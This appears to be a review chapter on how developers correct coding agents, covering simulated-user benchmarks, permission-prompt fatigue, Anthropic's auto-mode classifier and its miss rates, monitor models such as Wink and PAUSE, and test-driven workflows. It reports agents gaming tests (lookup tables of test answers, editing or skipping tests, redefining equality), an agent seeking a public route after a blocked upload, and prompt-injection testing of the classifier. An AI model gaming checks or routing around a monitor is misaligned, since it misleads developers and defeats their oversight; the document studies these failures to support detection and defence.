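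*SWE-INTERACT* ran each of 75 tasks from existing benchmarks in two ways. In one, the agent received the complete instructions at the start. In the other, it received a brief overview, and a simulated user inspected its work and raised further requirements one at a time. The simulated user behaves like the most common type of user in SWE-chat, an expert who writes short, casual messages and is particular about details. The same automatic checks scored the final code in both conditions.

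| Model | Solved, full instructions | Solved, gradual instructions | Cost per attempt, full and gradual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 51% | 27% | $5.09, $11.80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 48% | 25% | $2.78, $9.84 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 29% | 17% | $2.55, $7.40 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 25% | 15% | not reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21% | 19% | $2.96, $6.10 |

This is compatible with the 2025 observation that working step by step succeeds more often, because the two studies divide up different things. Kumar's developers divided the work and could explain each step before the agent wrote the code for it. The simulated user withholds information and often mentions a requirement only after the agent has built something that conflicts with it. The professionals who wrote a 70-step plan and gave the agent a few steps at a time avoided both problems, since the agent could have access to the whole design while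 the developer checked each part.

Late information explains only part of the loss. Raghavendra and colleagues also tested a simulated user who gave requirements more readily. With this user, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each solved 29% of the tasks, which was three and five more tasks, respectively, than with the demanding user in the matching run. Both scores were about 20 percentage points below the models' results with full instructions. The simulated user may have dropped some details when it rephrased the instructions.

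Better questions would have prevented only some of the failures. The team examined 287 failed attempts and had a model label the causes. Bugs in the code and forgotten requirements each made up about a third of the labels. Misunderstandings and bad assumptions made up about 14%. In another 12%, the simulated user never mentioned a necessary requirement. The researchers treat these as benchmark faults, although an agent that asked more questions might have learned some of the missing requirements. Kimi K2.6 usually submitted its work after the first correction, before the user could say what else was missing.

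Ask or Assume, a benchmark by Edwards and Schuster, tests asking more directly by hiding critical details in 500 coding tasks. Zhao and colleagues used 100 of these tasks to test a small model that reads each action an agent proposes. The model either lets the action through, sends it back with advice, or pauses the agent and asks a person a question. With this supervision, agents completed up to 10% more tasks. The gain was as high as 14% on ordinary tasks with nothing hidden, so much of the benefit probably comes from the advice rather than the questions. Deciding when to step in is also hard to teach. GPT-5.5 labelled the training examples using recorded sessions, but human reviewers still rejected a quarter of the interventions it proposed.

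Benchmark results are mixed on whether stronger models will solve the problem by themselves. *Dialogue-SWEBench* (King and Flanigan, 2026) tested agents on resolving software problems through conversation with a simulated user, and found that better coding models were not always better at the conversation. An agent that King and Flanigan designed for dialogue beat strong alternatives by 3% to 14%.

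*SWE-Together* gives more encouraging results. For its 109 tasks, Wu, Zhao and colleagues built a simulated user that pursues the original developer's goals and speaks up only when the new agent's work calls for it. They calculated a correction score by counting each explicit correction as 1 and each hint as 0.2. Opus 4.8 solved 63% of the tasks with an average score of 1.38 per task, while MiniMax-2.7, the weakest of seven models, solved 40% with an average of 2.17. Across the seven models, success rate and correction score had a correlation of -0.92. Stronger models needed less steering, but even the best needed the equivalent of more than one explicit correction per task. The two findings are compatible because *SWE-Together* measures how often the user has to object and provides little information about whether the agent asks good questions.

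All these numbers depend on how lifelike the simulated user is. Four people compared transcripts from *SWE-Together* with the originals and mistook the simulated user for the real one 46% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. In *SWE-INTERACT*, however, Opus 4.8 solved 31% of the tasks when GPT-5.5 played the user and 23% when Opus 4.7 did, apparently because GPT-5.5 inspected the work more closely and gave more detailed criticism. *SWE-Journey* (2026) tries to cover a wider range of users by simulating four types modelled on real interactions.

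The tasks are also narrower than everyday work. Wu, Zhao and colleagues kept fewer than 1% of their initial 11,260 sessions, choosing those with clear goals and results that a program could check. Their simulated user reads text and code but cannot see the screen, so it could not have objected to infinite scroll after looking at the page.

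## Approving actions and interrupting a running agent

While an agent is working, a developer can approve or refuse individual actions before they run, or stop the agent. Both require attention, and people quickly stop paying attention to permission prompts.

### Why permission prompts wear out

According to Anthropic, Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. Most commands are routine, and even a careful reader would approve nearly all of them, so the 97% doesn't prove carelessness. Plans also give people more to disagree with, because the agent may have misunderstood the task or left something out, which is rarely a concern with a prompt to run the tests. But a long run of harmless prompts leads people to expect the next one to be harmless too.

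The prompts are also hard to judge. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) notes that most prompts in commercial tools show only the raw command on a single line. A command such as "python3 setup.py" looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run any code in the script, as *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) points out. That paper traces 105 of 290 user reports partly to weak review by the user. In 80 of them the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt gave too little information for an informed decision. Some users accept the risk of automatic approval because they would otherwise face hundreds of prompts per session.

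Others permanently approve actions just to get rid of the prompt. Before a usability study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read permission prompts carefully, and 13 said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. Claude Code's settings suggest the same habit on a much larger scale. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule approving some shell commands in advance. Many of these rules cover every Python or Node program, which in practice allows almost any action. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts turned off.

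A tool that learns from approval clicks could misjudge what the user wants. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) argues that repeated approval may come from habit, fatigue or a need to keep working, and doesn't by itself mean that the user wants the tool to make the same decision for them in future.

Developers who carefully review an agent's code are not much more careful than others about approving its actions. Wu and colleagues asked their respondents how often they approved seven types of action without close review. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type this way, compared with 67% of everyone else, a difference that could easily be chance. Respondents were most careful about letting the agent read passwords and other sensitive files, which 21% often approved without close review, and least careful about letting it access the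 internet and outside services, which 36% often approved.

Developers who knew about the risks were not more careful either. Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who had not. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers who read diffs, however, were more careful with four types of action, including destructive commands and changes to production settings.

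These answers describe habits, some of which may be sensible. A developer who has seen the same test command fifty times has little reason to study it again. Researchers would have to show people dangerous commands to find out how many they approve.

### 1,053 testers and one dangerous command each

Anthropic ran such an experiment before it made auto mode the default in August 2026. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. It recorded whether the tester approved the command, which never ran in either case.

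The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. The testers caught about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode's rate stayed flat.

By Anthropic's counts, adding the testers' review of every action to auto mode's check would have raised the detection rate by about half a percentage point. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked 6 that auto mode allowed. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6%, and missed the other 110.

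There are good reasons not to apply the 13.6% to all developers. Anthropic sells Claude Code, commissioned the study and published it in a product announcement. The testers had no data of their own at risk, so they may have cared less than someone protecting a company database. But they knew about the evaluation, which could have made them more careful than usual. Some of the decline over a session may also reflect which testers reached 50 prompts, since people who click quickly get there sooner. Anthropic does not report how often the testers refused harmless commands.

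Still, the gap is very large, and the commands were meant to be obvious. Developers working on their own projects would catch just over half of them even if they were four times as good as the testers.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded how harmful each action was and how explicitly the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a production database, appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Because the sample contains only flagged sessions, neither figure measures how common such harm is in general. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Still, the difference in these real projects is in the same direction as in the experiment.

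### How the automatic check decides

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes three ways that auto mode handles a tool call. Actions that cannot change anything, such as reading and searching files, run without a check, as do actions that the user has approved in advance with a narrow rule. Edits to files inside the project also run without a check, because the developer can review and undo them later. Shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project go to a classifier, a language model that allows or blocks each one. Auto mode ignores very broad user rules, such as one allowing all Python programs, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.

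The classifier first makes a quick yes-or-no decision that leans towards blocking. If it flags an action, it checks the same material again, this time reasoning before it decides. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the first step alone wrongly flagged 8.5% of harmless actions. The second step cut this to 0.4%.

The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. The agent's explanations therefore can't influence the classifier's decision, and hostile instructions on a web page never reach it. But the classifier sometimes lacks information it needs. When the agent tries to cancel a job by number, for example, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked the number up or made it up.

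The central question is whether the user authorised the action. In one example based on an incident at Anthropic, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches", and the agent tried to delete branches from the shared server. The classifier is meant to block the deletion because it is irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

After a block, the agent receives the reason and usually looks for a safer way to continue. In another case at Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive, then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for approval, or stops if it is in a scripted run with nobody to ask.

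Letting the agent try another route after a refusal is efficient when the person objects to one particular command. It works less well when they object to the whole idea. *Let the Agent Do It?* observes that the agent's search for an alternative can then feel like overreach, even if the agent stays within its permissions.

Anthropic tested the check on 52 dangerous actions from its employees' sessions, and it let 17% through. With so few cases, the true rate could be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, it treated "clean up the PR" as permission to overwrite the history of a branch. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a benchmark of deliberately ambiguous requests in which automated permission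 systems also missed some actions that went beyond what the user had authorised.

Apollo Research, an AI safety company, later tested auto mode with synthetic attacks, and Anthropic used the results to strengthen it. The miss rate on those attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The 7% is not comparable with the 17% or the 11% in the experiment, because each comes from a different set of actions. A second outside firm, Trajectory Labs, hid malicious instructions in material the agent would read. None of its attacks succeeded against the newest Claude models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded with all permission checks turned off, so the models' own resistance explains almost all of that result.

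Since August 14, new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans have started in auto mode unless the user or an administrator had chosen another mode. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. Its engineers concede that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who actually examines every action.

Developers can also reduce prompts by limiting what a command can reach. A sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer, cut Claude Code's prompts by 84%, according to Anthropic figures quoted in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*. The sandbox must be configured correctly, and some jobs that use the network won't run inside it. The system tested in *Options, Not Clicks* narrows permissions by attaching a boundary, such as a single folder, to every "Always Allow", so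 that a careless click grants less access. Anthropic lets users write deny rules for actions that should never happen, and these rules apply in every permission mode.

An automatic classifier can take over most of the safety decisions that people now make at approval prompts. It does much less to reduce the corrections developers make most often, because it doesn't check edits inside the project. For example, it wouldn't check an agent's changes if the agent rewrote three extra files in the same project.

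### Interrupting instead of approving

As people gain experience with Claude Code, they approve fewer actions by hand and interrupt more. Anthropic found that users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share passed 40% by 750 sessions. Interruptions rose from 5% of turns to about 9%. These figures date from before auto mode became the default, so the experienced users had deliberately changed their settings.

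Anthropic interprets this as a change of strategy. New users check each action before it runs and seldom need to stop the agent later, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. The survey by Wu and colleagues is consistent with this interpretation: 57% of respondents said they watched the agent's output and intervened when needed.

Other explanations could account for part of the rise. A turn without approval prompts contains more actions that nobody has reviewed, so there is more to interrupt. People who reach 750 sessions liked the tool enough to keep using it, and they may have worked differently from the start. The data don't show whether experienced users catch a larger share of the agent's mistakes.

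Interrupting works well for mistakes that develop over minutes, such as an agent pursuing the wrong design, but it offers little protection against a command that deletes a database in under a second. A developer who turns off approval prompts and watches the agent instead therefore still needs another check on dangerous actions before they run.

Judging by the reasons listed earlier, software could take over some of the interrupting in Anthropic's sample. In 17% of interruptions the agent was slow or did too much, and a program could detect much of this. Software can also help with the one-third of interruptions that supplied missing context or a correction, but only when the missing facts are somewhere in the project. People would still interrupt a better agent to take over or because they had changed the requirements, and there is no reason to prevent that.

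### Redirect or restart

A running agent is easy to stop but can be hard to correct. In *From Watching to Steering*, Yan, Lei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 experienced users of coding agents, who found the available ways of correcting a run too coarse. Letting the agent continue could spread its earlier errors, while restarting meant losing work they had already checked. A new message leaves the mistaken assumptions in the conversation and the code based on them in the project, and the agent may keep building on both. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 37% of developers said they often restarted sessions that had become too long or confused.

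Yan and colleagues built VibeTrace, a tool that displays an agent's run as a diagram of steps. A developer can go back to an earlier step, give a new instruction and branch off from there, keeping everything before that point. In a test with 20 people, those using the diagrams answered 95% of questions about what an agent had done and where it had gone wrong, against 76% for those reading ordinary logs. The diagram users also took less than half as long. The test did not measure whether branching led to better code.

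In *PAUSE*, Patel, Tan and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence on what makes a redirection work. They took 223 failed attempts by Qwen3-Coder, a small open model, to fix real software bugs. They restored each attempt to a point shortly before the agent first edited the source code, then let the agent continue under different conditions.

| How the failed attempt continued | Bugs fixed, out of 223 |
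|---|---|
| No new message | 9 (4%) |
| A prompt to reconsider its earlier reasoning | 13 (6%) |
| A repair plan by the same model | 12 (5%) |
| A repair plan by a stronger model, GPT-5.6 Sol | 79 (35%) |
| The same GPT-5.6 Sol plan, but starting from scratch | 81 (36%) |

Telling the agent to think again barely helped, while giving it a good plan fixed about a third of the failures. Restarting with the same plan fixed two more bugs but took twice as many model calls. Late plans worked about as well as early ones. On the tasks where the team could compare the two, plans delivered after 90% of the run fixed 32% of failures and plans delivered before the first edit fixed 35%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

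This suggests that developers gain little by continuing a session with only "that's wrong, try again", but can often avoid a restart by giving a specific diagnosis. However, bug fixes on a benchmark are shorter than many of the sessions people abandon. Restarting may help more than it did here in a session of several hours, where the harness has already replaced the early conversation with a summary.

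### Software that corrects the agent

If a concrete, well-timed correction is what helps, it doesn't always have to come from a person. *Wink*, which ran at Meta, used a second model to read the record of a run every few steps and look for three classes of misbehaviour. The researchers found at least one of the three classes in 29% of about 43,000 runs.

The first class, specification drift, covers agents that ignore instructions (16% of runs) or make changes nobody requested (7%). Reasoning problems are mainly loops, in which an agent repeats the same steps without progress (5%). Tool call failures are repeated malformed or unsuccessful actions (14%). When *Wink* detected a problem, it added a note to the conversation without showing it to the developer. One developer had asked the agent to run a particular review tool in its thorough mode, but the agent began reading the code itself. The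 note repeated the instruction, and the agent ran the tool.

In the live trial mentioned earlier, *Wink* was switched on for half of the traffic for 15 days, and interventions per session fell by 4.2%. Agents also used 5.3% fewer tokens (the units of text a model processes), and the share of tool calls that failed fell from 5.29% to 5.07%. These gains look small next to the team's figures for recovery. As judged by a model, agents recovered in 91% of the runs that received one note and 79% of those that received several.

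The two results measure different things. An agent counted as recovered if it stopped misbehaving and made progress over the next 15 steps, whether or not the engineer liked the outcome. Some agents had already recovered by the time the note arrived. A note could also lead an agent to stop and consult the engineer, which adds a turn. In 37% of the failed recoveries the team studied, the agent ignored the note, much as agents ignore instructions from people.

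*Wink* could most plausibly replace the messages in which a developer repeats an instruction, breaks a loop or supplies the right argument for a command. In these cases a person has to notice the problem, but the information needed to correct it is already in the conversation.

Zhao and colleagues try to prevent the bad step by having the small model introduced above check each action before it runs. To train it, they gave a larger model recorded actions along with what happened next, and had it judge each action. The small model then learned to make similar judgments without the information about what happened next.

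On 50 bug-fixing tasks, Qwen3-Coder solved 15 by itself (30%) and 22 with the small model reviewing its actions (44%). In one task, the agent was trying to stop a documentation tool from showing false warnings, but was about to add a condition that did nothing. The small model blocked the edit and prompted the agent to make a more focused fix. The agent then moved the check to the right place, and the tests passed.

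The small model intervened 242 times across the 50 tasks, or about five times per task. Zhao and colleagues judged 109 of these interventions helpful, 106 neutral and 27 harmful. A needless intervention usually only makes the agent try again. The gain was smaller with a stronger agent. Claude Sonnet 4.6 went from 60% to 66%, a difference of three tasks, and used over 50% more tokens.

Even for Qwen3-Coder, the gain of seven solved tasks is uncertain, because a small change in the method can shift the result by several tasks. When the researchers reused some of the small model's earlier calculations to save computation, the number of solved tasks fell from 22 to 18, although a check of 896 decisions about whether to intervene found that only three had changed.

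A model like this could replace some of the interruptions in which a developer points out a wrong technical approach. It can also pause the agent and ask a question. The developer still has to answer, but may not have to watch for when the agent needs help.

*PAUSE*, Patel and colleagues' system, intervenes only once, when the agent first tries to edit the project's source code. It blocks that edit, and a stronger model reads the task and the record of the run so far and writes a repair plan. The agent then continues with the plan in its conversation. In the runs the team analysed, the first edit typically came 60% of the way through, after the agent had explored the project and tried to reproduce the bug.

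Qwen3-Coder's success rate on 500 tasks rose from 50.2% to 65.0% when it used plans by GPT-5.6 Sol, which cost about five cents per task. A system that reviewed the agent's work throughout the run reached 67.6%, which was not significantly better, and its planning cost nine times as much. *PAUSE* can fail to intervene at the intended point if an agent edits the code through shell commands instead of the editing tool.

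As the table shows, the benefit depends heavily on who writes the plan. Qwen3-Coder gained little from its own plans, and it did slightly worse overall with another weak model's plans than with no intervention. Much of the improvement therefore comes from a strong model helping a weak one. A developer who already uses the strongest model available can't get plans from a stronger one, though they might write better plans themselves.

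*PAUSE* could replace corrections of a wrong diagnosis or a poor approach if the evidence is already in the record. Its timing may also help human reviewers, because a plan written just before the first edit can draw on what the agent has learned about the code, while one written at the start of a session may be mostly guesswork. Patel and colleagues did not test a human planner.

The tasks in both benchmarks come with a bug report and tests that determine whether a fix is correct, so the gains come from repairing faults. A planner for the meme page would have had the same three-word request as the agent, and might well have planned infinite scroll too.

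## Correcting through tests

If a developer tells an agent that a price is wrong and a later change brings the mistake back, the developer has to notice it and report it again. If the developer puts the right price in a test instead, the agent can check it after every edit without asking anyone. A test is also harder to misread than a message, because it specifies one input and the expected output.

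Suppose an online shop's rule is "orders over $100 get 10% off", and a developer asks an agent to add it to the checkout. The shop's owner may have meant to include orders of exactly $100.

| Order total | Price if the discount starts above $100 | Price if it starts at $100 |
|---|---|---|
| $50 | $50 | $50 |
| $100 | $100 | $90 |
| $200 | $180 | $180 |

Tests at $50 and $200 pass under both readings, so they would pass even if the agent had guessed wrong. But to write a test at exactly $100, the developer has to choose $100 or $90 as the expected result, which means asking the owner one short question. The answer holds for every later version of the code. In the code, the two readings differ by a single character (`>` or `>=`), which a reviewer could easily miss.

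The test settles only that case. Other questions, such as whether shipping counts towards the $100 or what happens to the discount when a customer returns half the order, each need their own answer and test.

### Finding out what the developer means

Software can help developers find important cases they haven't thought of. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues, 2022) introduced a system for this called TiCoder. A language model writes several candidate programs and some candidate tests for a request. TiCoder runs the tests on the programs, prompts the user to say whether a particular test is right, and discards the programs that contradict the answer.

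The best test to ask about is the one that divides the programs most evenly. Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024), in *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, scored each test by how many programs pass it and how many fail:

score = min(*pass*, *fail*) / max(*pass*, *fail*)

If a model writes ten programs for the discount, six might charge $90 for a $100 order and four might charge the full $100. A test with a $100 order then scores 4/6, or about 0.67, and either answer eliminates at least four programs. A test with a $200 order scores 0 because all ten programs pass it, so asking about it would waste the user's time.

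In an early experiment with an OpenAI model from 2021, one to five answers from a simulated user raised the share of problems solved on the first suggestion by 22 to 38 percentage points on one set of short Python exercises and by 25 to 54 points on another. In a second experiment, with four later models, the average gain was 46 points within five questions. The simulated user never made a mistake in either experiment, because its answers came from a known correct solution.

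Fakhoury and colleagues also tested 15 programmers from industry and universities. For each of three tasks, the participants saw up to five candidate programs and had to find the correct one, if there was one. They succeeded 40% of the time when they saw only the programs and 84% when they first judged two tests as right or wrong. When they had to type the expected output themselves, they succeeded 64% of the time, which was not significantly better than when they saw only the programs.

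One task shows why typing an answer was harder. The program had to find the smallest number missing from a sorted list, counting from 0. For the list 1, 2, 4, 6, everyone who was shown the correct answer, 0, accepted it, but half of those who had to supply the answer typed 3. Checking an answer is easier than producing one, although Fakhoury and colleagues point out that people might also have accepted 3 if it had been proposed.

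These experiments used functions of a few lines and models that are now long out of date. The title of Lahiri's *Intent Formalization* (2026) refers to turning what a user informally wants into statements a computer can check, of which tests are the simplest kind. Lahiri lists scale among the open problems, because writing many versions of a large program to see where they differ takes a lot of computation. The method also depends on the versions differing. If all ten programs for the meme page used infinite scroll, TiCoder would not prompt the user about scrolling, because no test would separate the programs on that point.

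*Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (Kasibatla, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) extended the idea to whole projects. The tool, Aporia, reads the code and asks the developer yes-or-no questions about the design, such as whether to hide reviewers' identities from a paper's authors. It saves each answer in a list and writes tests for that answer. When the developer is satisfied with the list, an agent writes the feature and runs the tests.

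Fourteen programmers used Aporia for one 25-minute task and Claude Code for another, both with the same underlying model. Afterwards they described from memory what their software did, and the researchers compared the descriptions with the code. The code contradicted 12.1% of the rules people described after using Claude Code and 4.7% after using Aporia. One participant wrote that unrelated users could see nothing, but anyone could open the papers' PDF files.

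Most of this benefit probably came from the questions. Participants made about three times as many design decisions with Aporia, but 11 of the 14 said they did not always engage with the tests from either tool. They preferred to consult the list of decisions and try the product by hand. The questions didn't guarantee careful thought, as one participant admitted to "just kind of clicking yes" on some of them.

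Tests of this kind are most useful when a request leaves something out. Tang and colleagues found such omissions in 44% of the episodes in which an agent misread what the developer wanted.

### Who should write the tests

Someone who knows the owner's answer can write the right price into a test. People have limited patience for writing tests, but agents can write them instead. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) compares agent-written and human-written tests by adding small faults to working code and counting how many the tests catch. Claude's tests caught 75% of the faults, Cursor's 65%, Codex's 55% and the human-written ones 57%. The human-written tests caught more faults per test, an average of 3.4 compared with 0.24 for Claude's.

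This measure favours agents in one respect, because tests score well if they detect a change in the code's current behaviour, even if that behaviour is wrong. For example, a typical deliberate fault changes `>` to `>=` in the discount code, and a test at exactly $100 will catch it whether the test expects $100 or $90.

An agent can also build its misreading of a request into its own tests, as happened with the scroll test for the meme page. *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (Mohsin, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured this problem on bug fixes by a small open model. The researchers ran the model's tests on a fixed collection of correct and incorrect fixes, and only 27% of the fixes that passed were correct. Training the model with rewards for tests that failed on known wrong fixes raised this to 42%. Both percentages depend on how many wrong fixes were in the collection, but passing the untrained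 model's tests was clearly weak evidence that a fix was correct.

Mohsin and colleagues found that having the agent review its own fix repeatedly didn't help much, since 78% to 85% of the reviews led to no change in the code. They got better results by running each test on the code with and without the fix, and not counting tests that passed both times. A search built around this check solved 52.8% of 500 problems, compared with 46.8% for eight independent attempts, and took about half as many steps. The search also paired different places in the code with different repair approaches, so the check may account for only part of the gain.

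Agents can still benefit from writing tests before code. *TDD-Agent* (2026) describes a system that writes the tests first, then improves the tests and code together. The system beat the alternatives it was compared with. Many of its remaining failures came from tests that missed a defect in the code.

An agent that writes tests without seeing the code cannot copy the code's mistakes into them. *The Productivity-Reliability Paradox* (2026) describes one such arrangement, in which one agent turns a description of the desired behaviour into tests and a second writes code until they pass. Both agents still work from the same description, so a failing test exposes an ambiguity only when they interpret the ambiguous wording differently.

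The separate tester also has to be accurate. In *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026), agents built web applications and a second model judged the results. When Qwen3.5 was the judge, its wrong verdicts led the developing agent to repair things that worked, which used up the allotted rounds of feedback before the agent reached the real defects.

It makes sense for the person to decide the expected result in the few cases where the intended behaviour is unclear, and to leave the other tests to an agent, preferably one that didn't write the code. The person then has to type only those expected results.

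### Passing the tests without doing the task

An agent working to pass tests can also do so in ways the developer never intended. It can write code that recognises the tested inputs, such as a checkout that returns $90 when the total is exactly $100 and ignores the discount otherwise. It can weaken, skip or delete a failing test. Or it can run its code and record the output as the expected result, so that the test passes whether or not the output is correct.

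*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case of the first. An agent was supposed to build a compiler, a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run. Instead, it ran the test programs through an existing compiler, saved the outputs in a 2,900-line table and looked up the answer whenever it recognised an input. The result passed 97% of the tests the agent could see and none of the hidden ones. An earlier attempt in the same run had produced a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones, but the software managing the run discarded it because its visible score was lower.

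*SpecBench* has 30 tasks, ranging from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check features one at a time, and the hidden tests check the same features in combination. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests but often scored much lower on the hidden ones. The gap was 43 to 48 percentage points for Claude Code running Opus 4.6. Larger programs had wider gaps. Among the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in code size.

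Zhao and colleagues call this the reward hacking gap. Reward hacking means earning a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure, but a gap can appear without any cheating. If four features each work in 90% of situations, independently of one another, a query that needs all four works in only about 66% (0.9⁴). In one database task, the agent wrote separate code for each type of query, and that code failed when a single query combined them. Poor design of this kind was much more common than deliberate exploits like the lookup table.

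Adding visible tests that combined features cut the gap on the database task from 35 points to 9, but widened the gap on the compiler task by 25 points. Extra tests seem to help when the agent is able to build the right thing and lacks only the feedback to do so.

Researchers measure cheating more directly by giving agents tasks they cannot complete honestly. *Truthgate* (2026) describes ImpossibleBench, which alters existing coding problems so that an agent can pass the tests only by cheating. In the discount example, the instructions might clearly exclude orders of exactly $100 while the test requires a total of $90 for such an order. An honest agent would report the contradiction or fail the test. Leading models often passed by editing tests, writing special cases for the tested inputs, or redefining "equal" so that the test's comparison succeeded.

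Newer models cheat less. According to *Reward Hacking*, an online digest of the system card (the safety report published with a model) for Claude Mythos Preview, that model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, compared with 45% for Opus 4.6. Telling the models not to cheat lowered the rates to 20% for Mythos Preview and 37.5% for Opus 4.6, so the instruction also had a larger effect on the newer model. All four figures are multiples of 2.5%, which suggests that the set of problems was small.

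Later reports are consistent with this but less detailed. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 describes the model as less likely than earlier ones to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) says the company has extended its alignment tests to impossible tasks. Cawley's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* (December 2026) covers a report that the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. Deliberate cheating therefore seems to be declining, but failures like the database agent's may not decline with it, because a model can make that mistake without intending to cheat.

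Many of these tricks are visible in the diff. The following signs come mostly from *TestJack* (2026), an audit method for coding benchmarks, and *The Verification Horizon* (2026), which sorts the ways agents have gamed software tasks:

- The code contains exact values, file names or ID numbers that also appear in the tests.
- A chain of conditions matches the tested inputs and little else.
- The program checks whether it is running inside a test, for example by reading the variable `PYTEST_CURRENT_TEST`, or opens the test files while it runs.
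- The agent has skipped tests, loosened their conditions or updated the stored outputs they compare against.
- The change touches the software that runs the tests, although the task had nothing to do with it.

The session log can support a suspicion that the agent special-cased a test, for instance if a long series of failed runs ends with a tiny edit that handles one case. *TestJack* treats such logs as supporting evidence only. A better check is to change a suspicious input slightly. If the checkout gives the right price for $200 and the wrong one for $201, the agent has probably special-cased the test.

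Another model can look for these signs too, but it will miss some. Zhao and colleagues cite a collection of 517 agent runs containing such tricks, of which GPT-5.2 detected 63%.

### A working procedure

Before the agent writes any code, the developer can ask it to list the inputs on which reasonable people might expect different results. For the discount, the list would include an order of exactly $100 and an order that goes over $100 only because of shipping. The agent proposes an expected result for each, the developer confirms or changes it, and the agent turns the results into tests.

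Writing tests first makes the most sense for rules about money, permissions and data formats, and for bugs, where the test can reproduce the failure. It makes less sense when the developer needs to see a rough version first. Some of Aporia's users also said they would rather use an ordinary agent for small edits.

The agent should run each new test on the old code before changing anything. A test that expects a $200 purchase to come to $180 should fail while the shop has no discount. If it passes, it isn't testing the discount. The $50 test should pass both before and after the change, because it checks behaviour that should stay the same.

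Existing tests matter as much as new ones, and a general instruction to work test-first can draw an agent's attention away from them. In *TDAD* (2026), agents told to write tests first, but not which existing tests to check, broke working behaviour more often than agents not told to write tests first. *TDAD* introduces a tool that identifies the tests a change could affect and lists them for the agent.

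Few developers will read hundreds of tests, so they should closely read the ones that record a decision or guard against serious harm, and check the expected result in each. For example, a developer who reads only five of the checkout tests should include the one at $100. For the other tests, a list of one-line summaries is usually enough to spot a missing case.

Once the developer has approved a test, file permissions should prevent the agent from changing it, because agents do not always follow instructions. *The Verification Horizon* describes an agent that created a file in the test folder of Django, a web framework, despite an instruction to leave that folder alone, though the file was probably harmless. The final run should also use a fresh copy of the approved tests, so that edits to the agent's copy have no effect.

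The developer can also hide a few tests from the agent. *SpecBench* suggests that each of these should combine features, for example by testing an order with a discount, a voucher and a partial return. If a hidden test fails, the developer can describe the wrong behaviour without showing the test. A test the agent has seen still works as a regular check but no longer provides independent evidence. Fully automated projects go further and hide whole scenarios from the agent.

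When code fails a test, the agent should stop and report the conflict rather than change whichever is easier, because either may be wrong. OpenAI found that tests from open-source projects can be too strict because they were written to check one particular change. Such a test might reject a correct checkout because its error message is worded differently. The developer should check what the shop needs, then correct the code or the test. If the need is unclear, someone has to ask the owner again. Any change to an approved test should go into a separate commit with a reason, so that a reviewer doesn't miss it among the other edits.

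### Changes that pass the tests but nobody would merge

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked people who maintain open-source software whether they would accept agents' work that had passed its tests (METR, 2026). Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 pull requests by five models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had accepted, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one.

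The maintainers accepted only 68% of those human changes, so METR treated 68% as the ceiling. A model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected about half of the changes that passed the tests. Their reasons included poor code quality, damage to other parts of the project and failure to solve the problem. Better tests might have caught the last two, but code quality is harder to test.

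The agents got one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review, so METR doesn't treat the result as a limit on what the models can do. But the maintainers were lenient in ignoring whether a change included proper tests. The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is well over a year behind the current ones, and the progress between the last two Anthropic models was mostly in code quality. Today's share of rejected changes may therefore be considerably lower.

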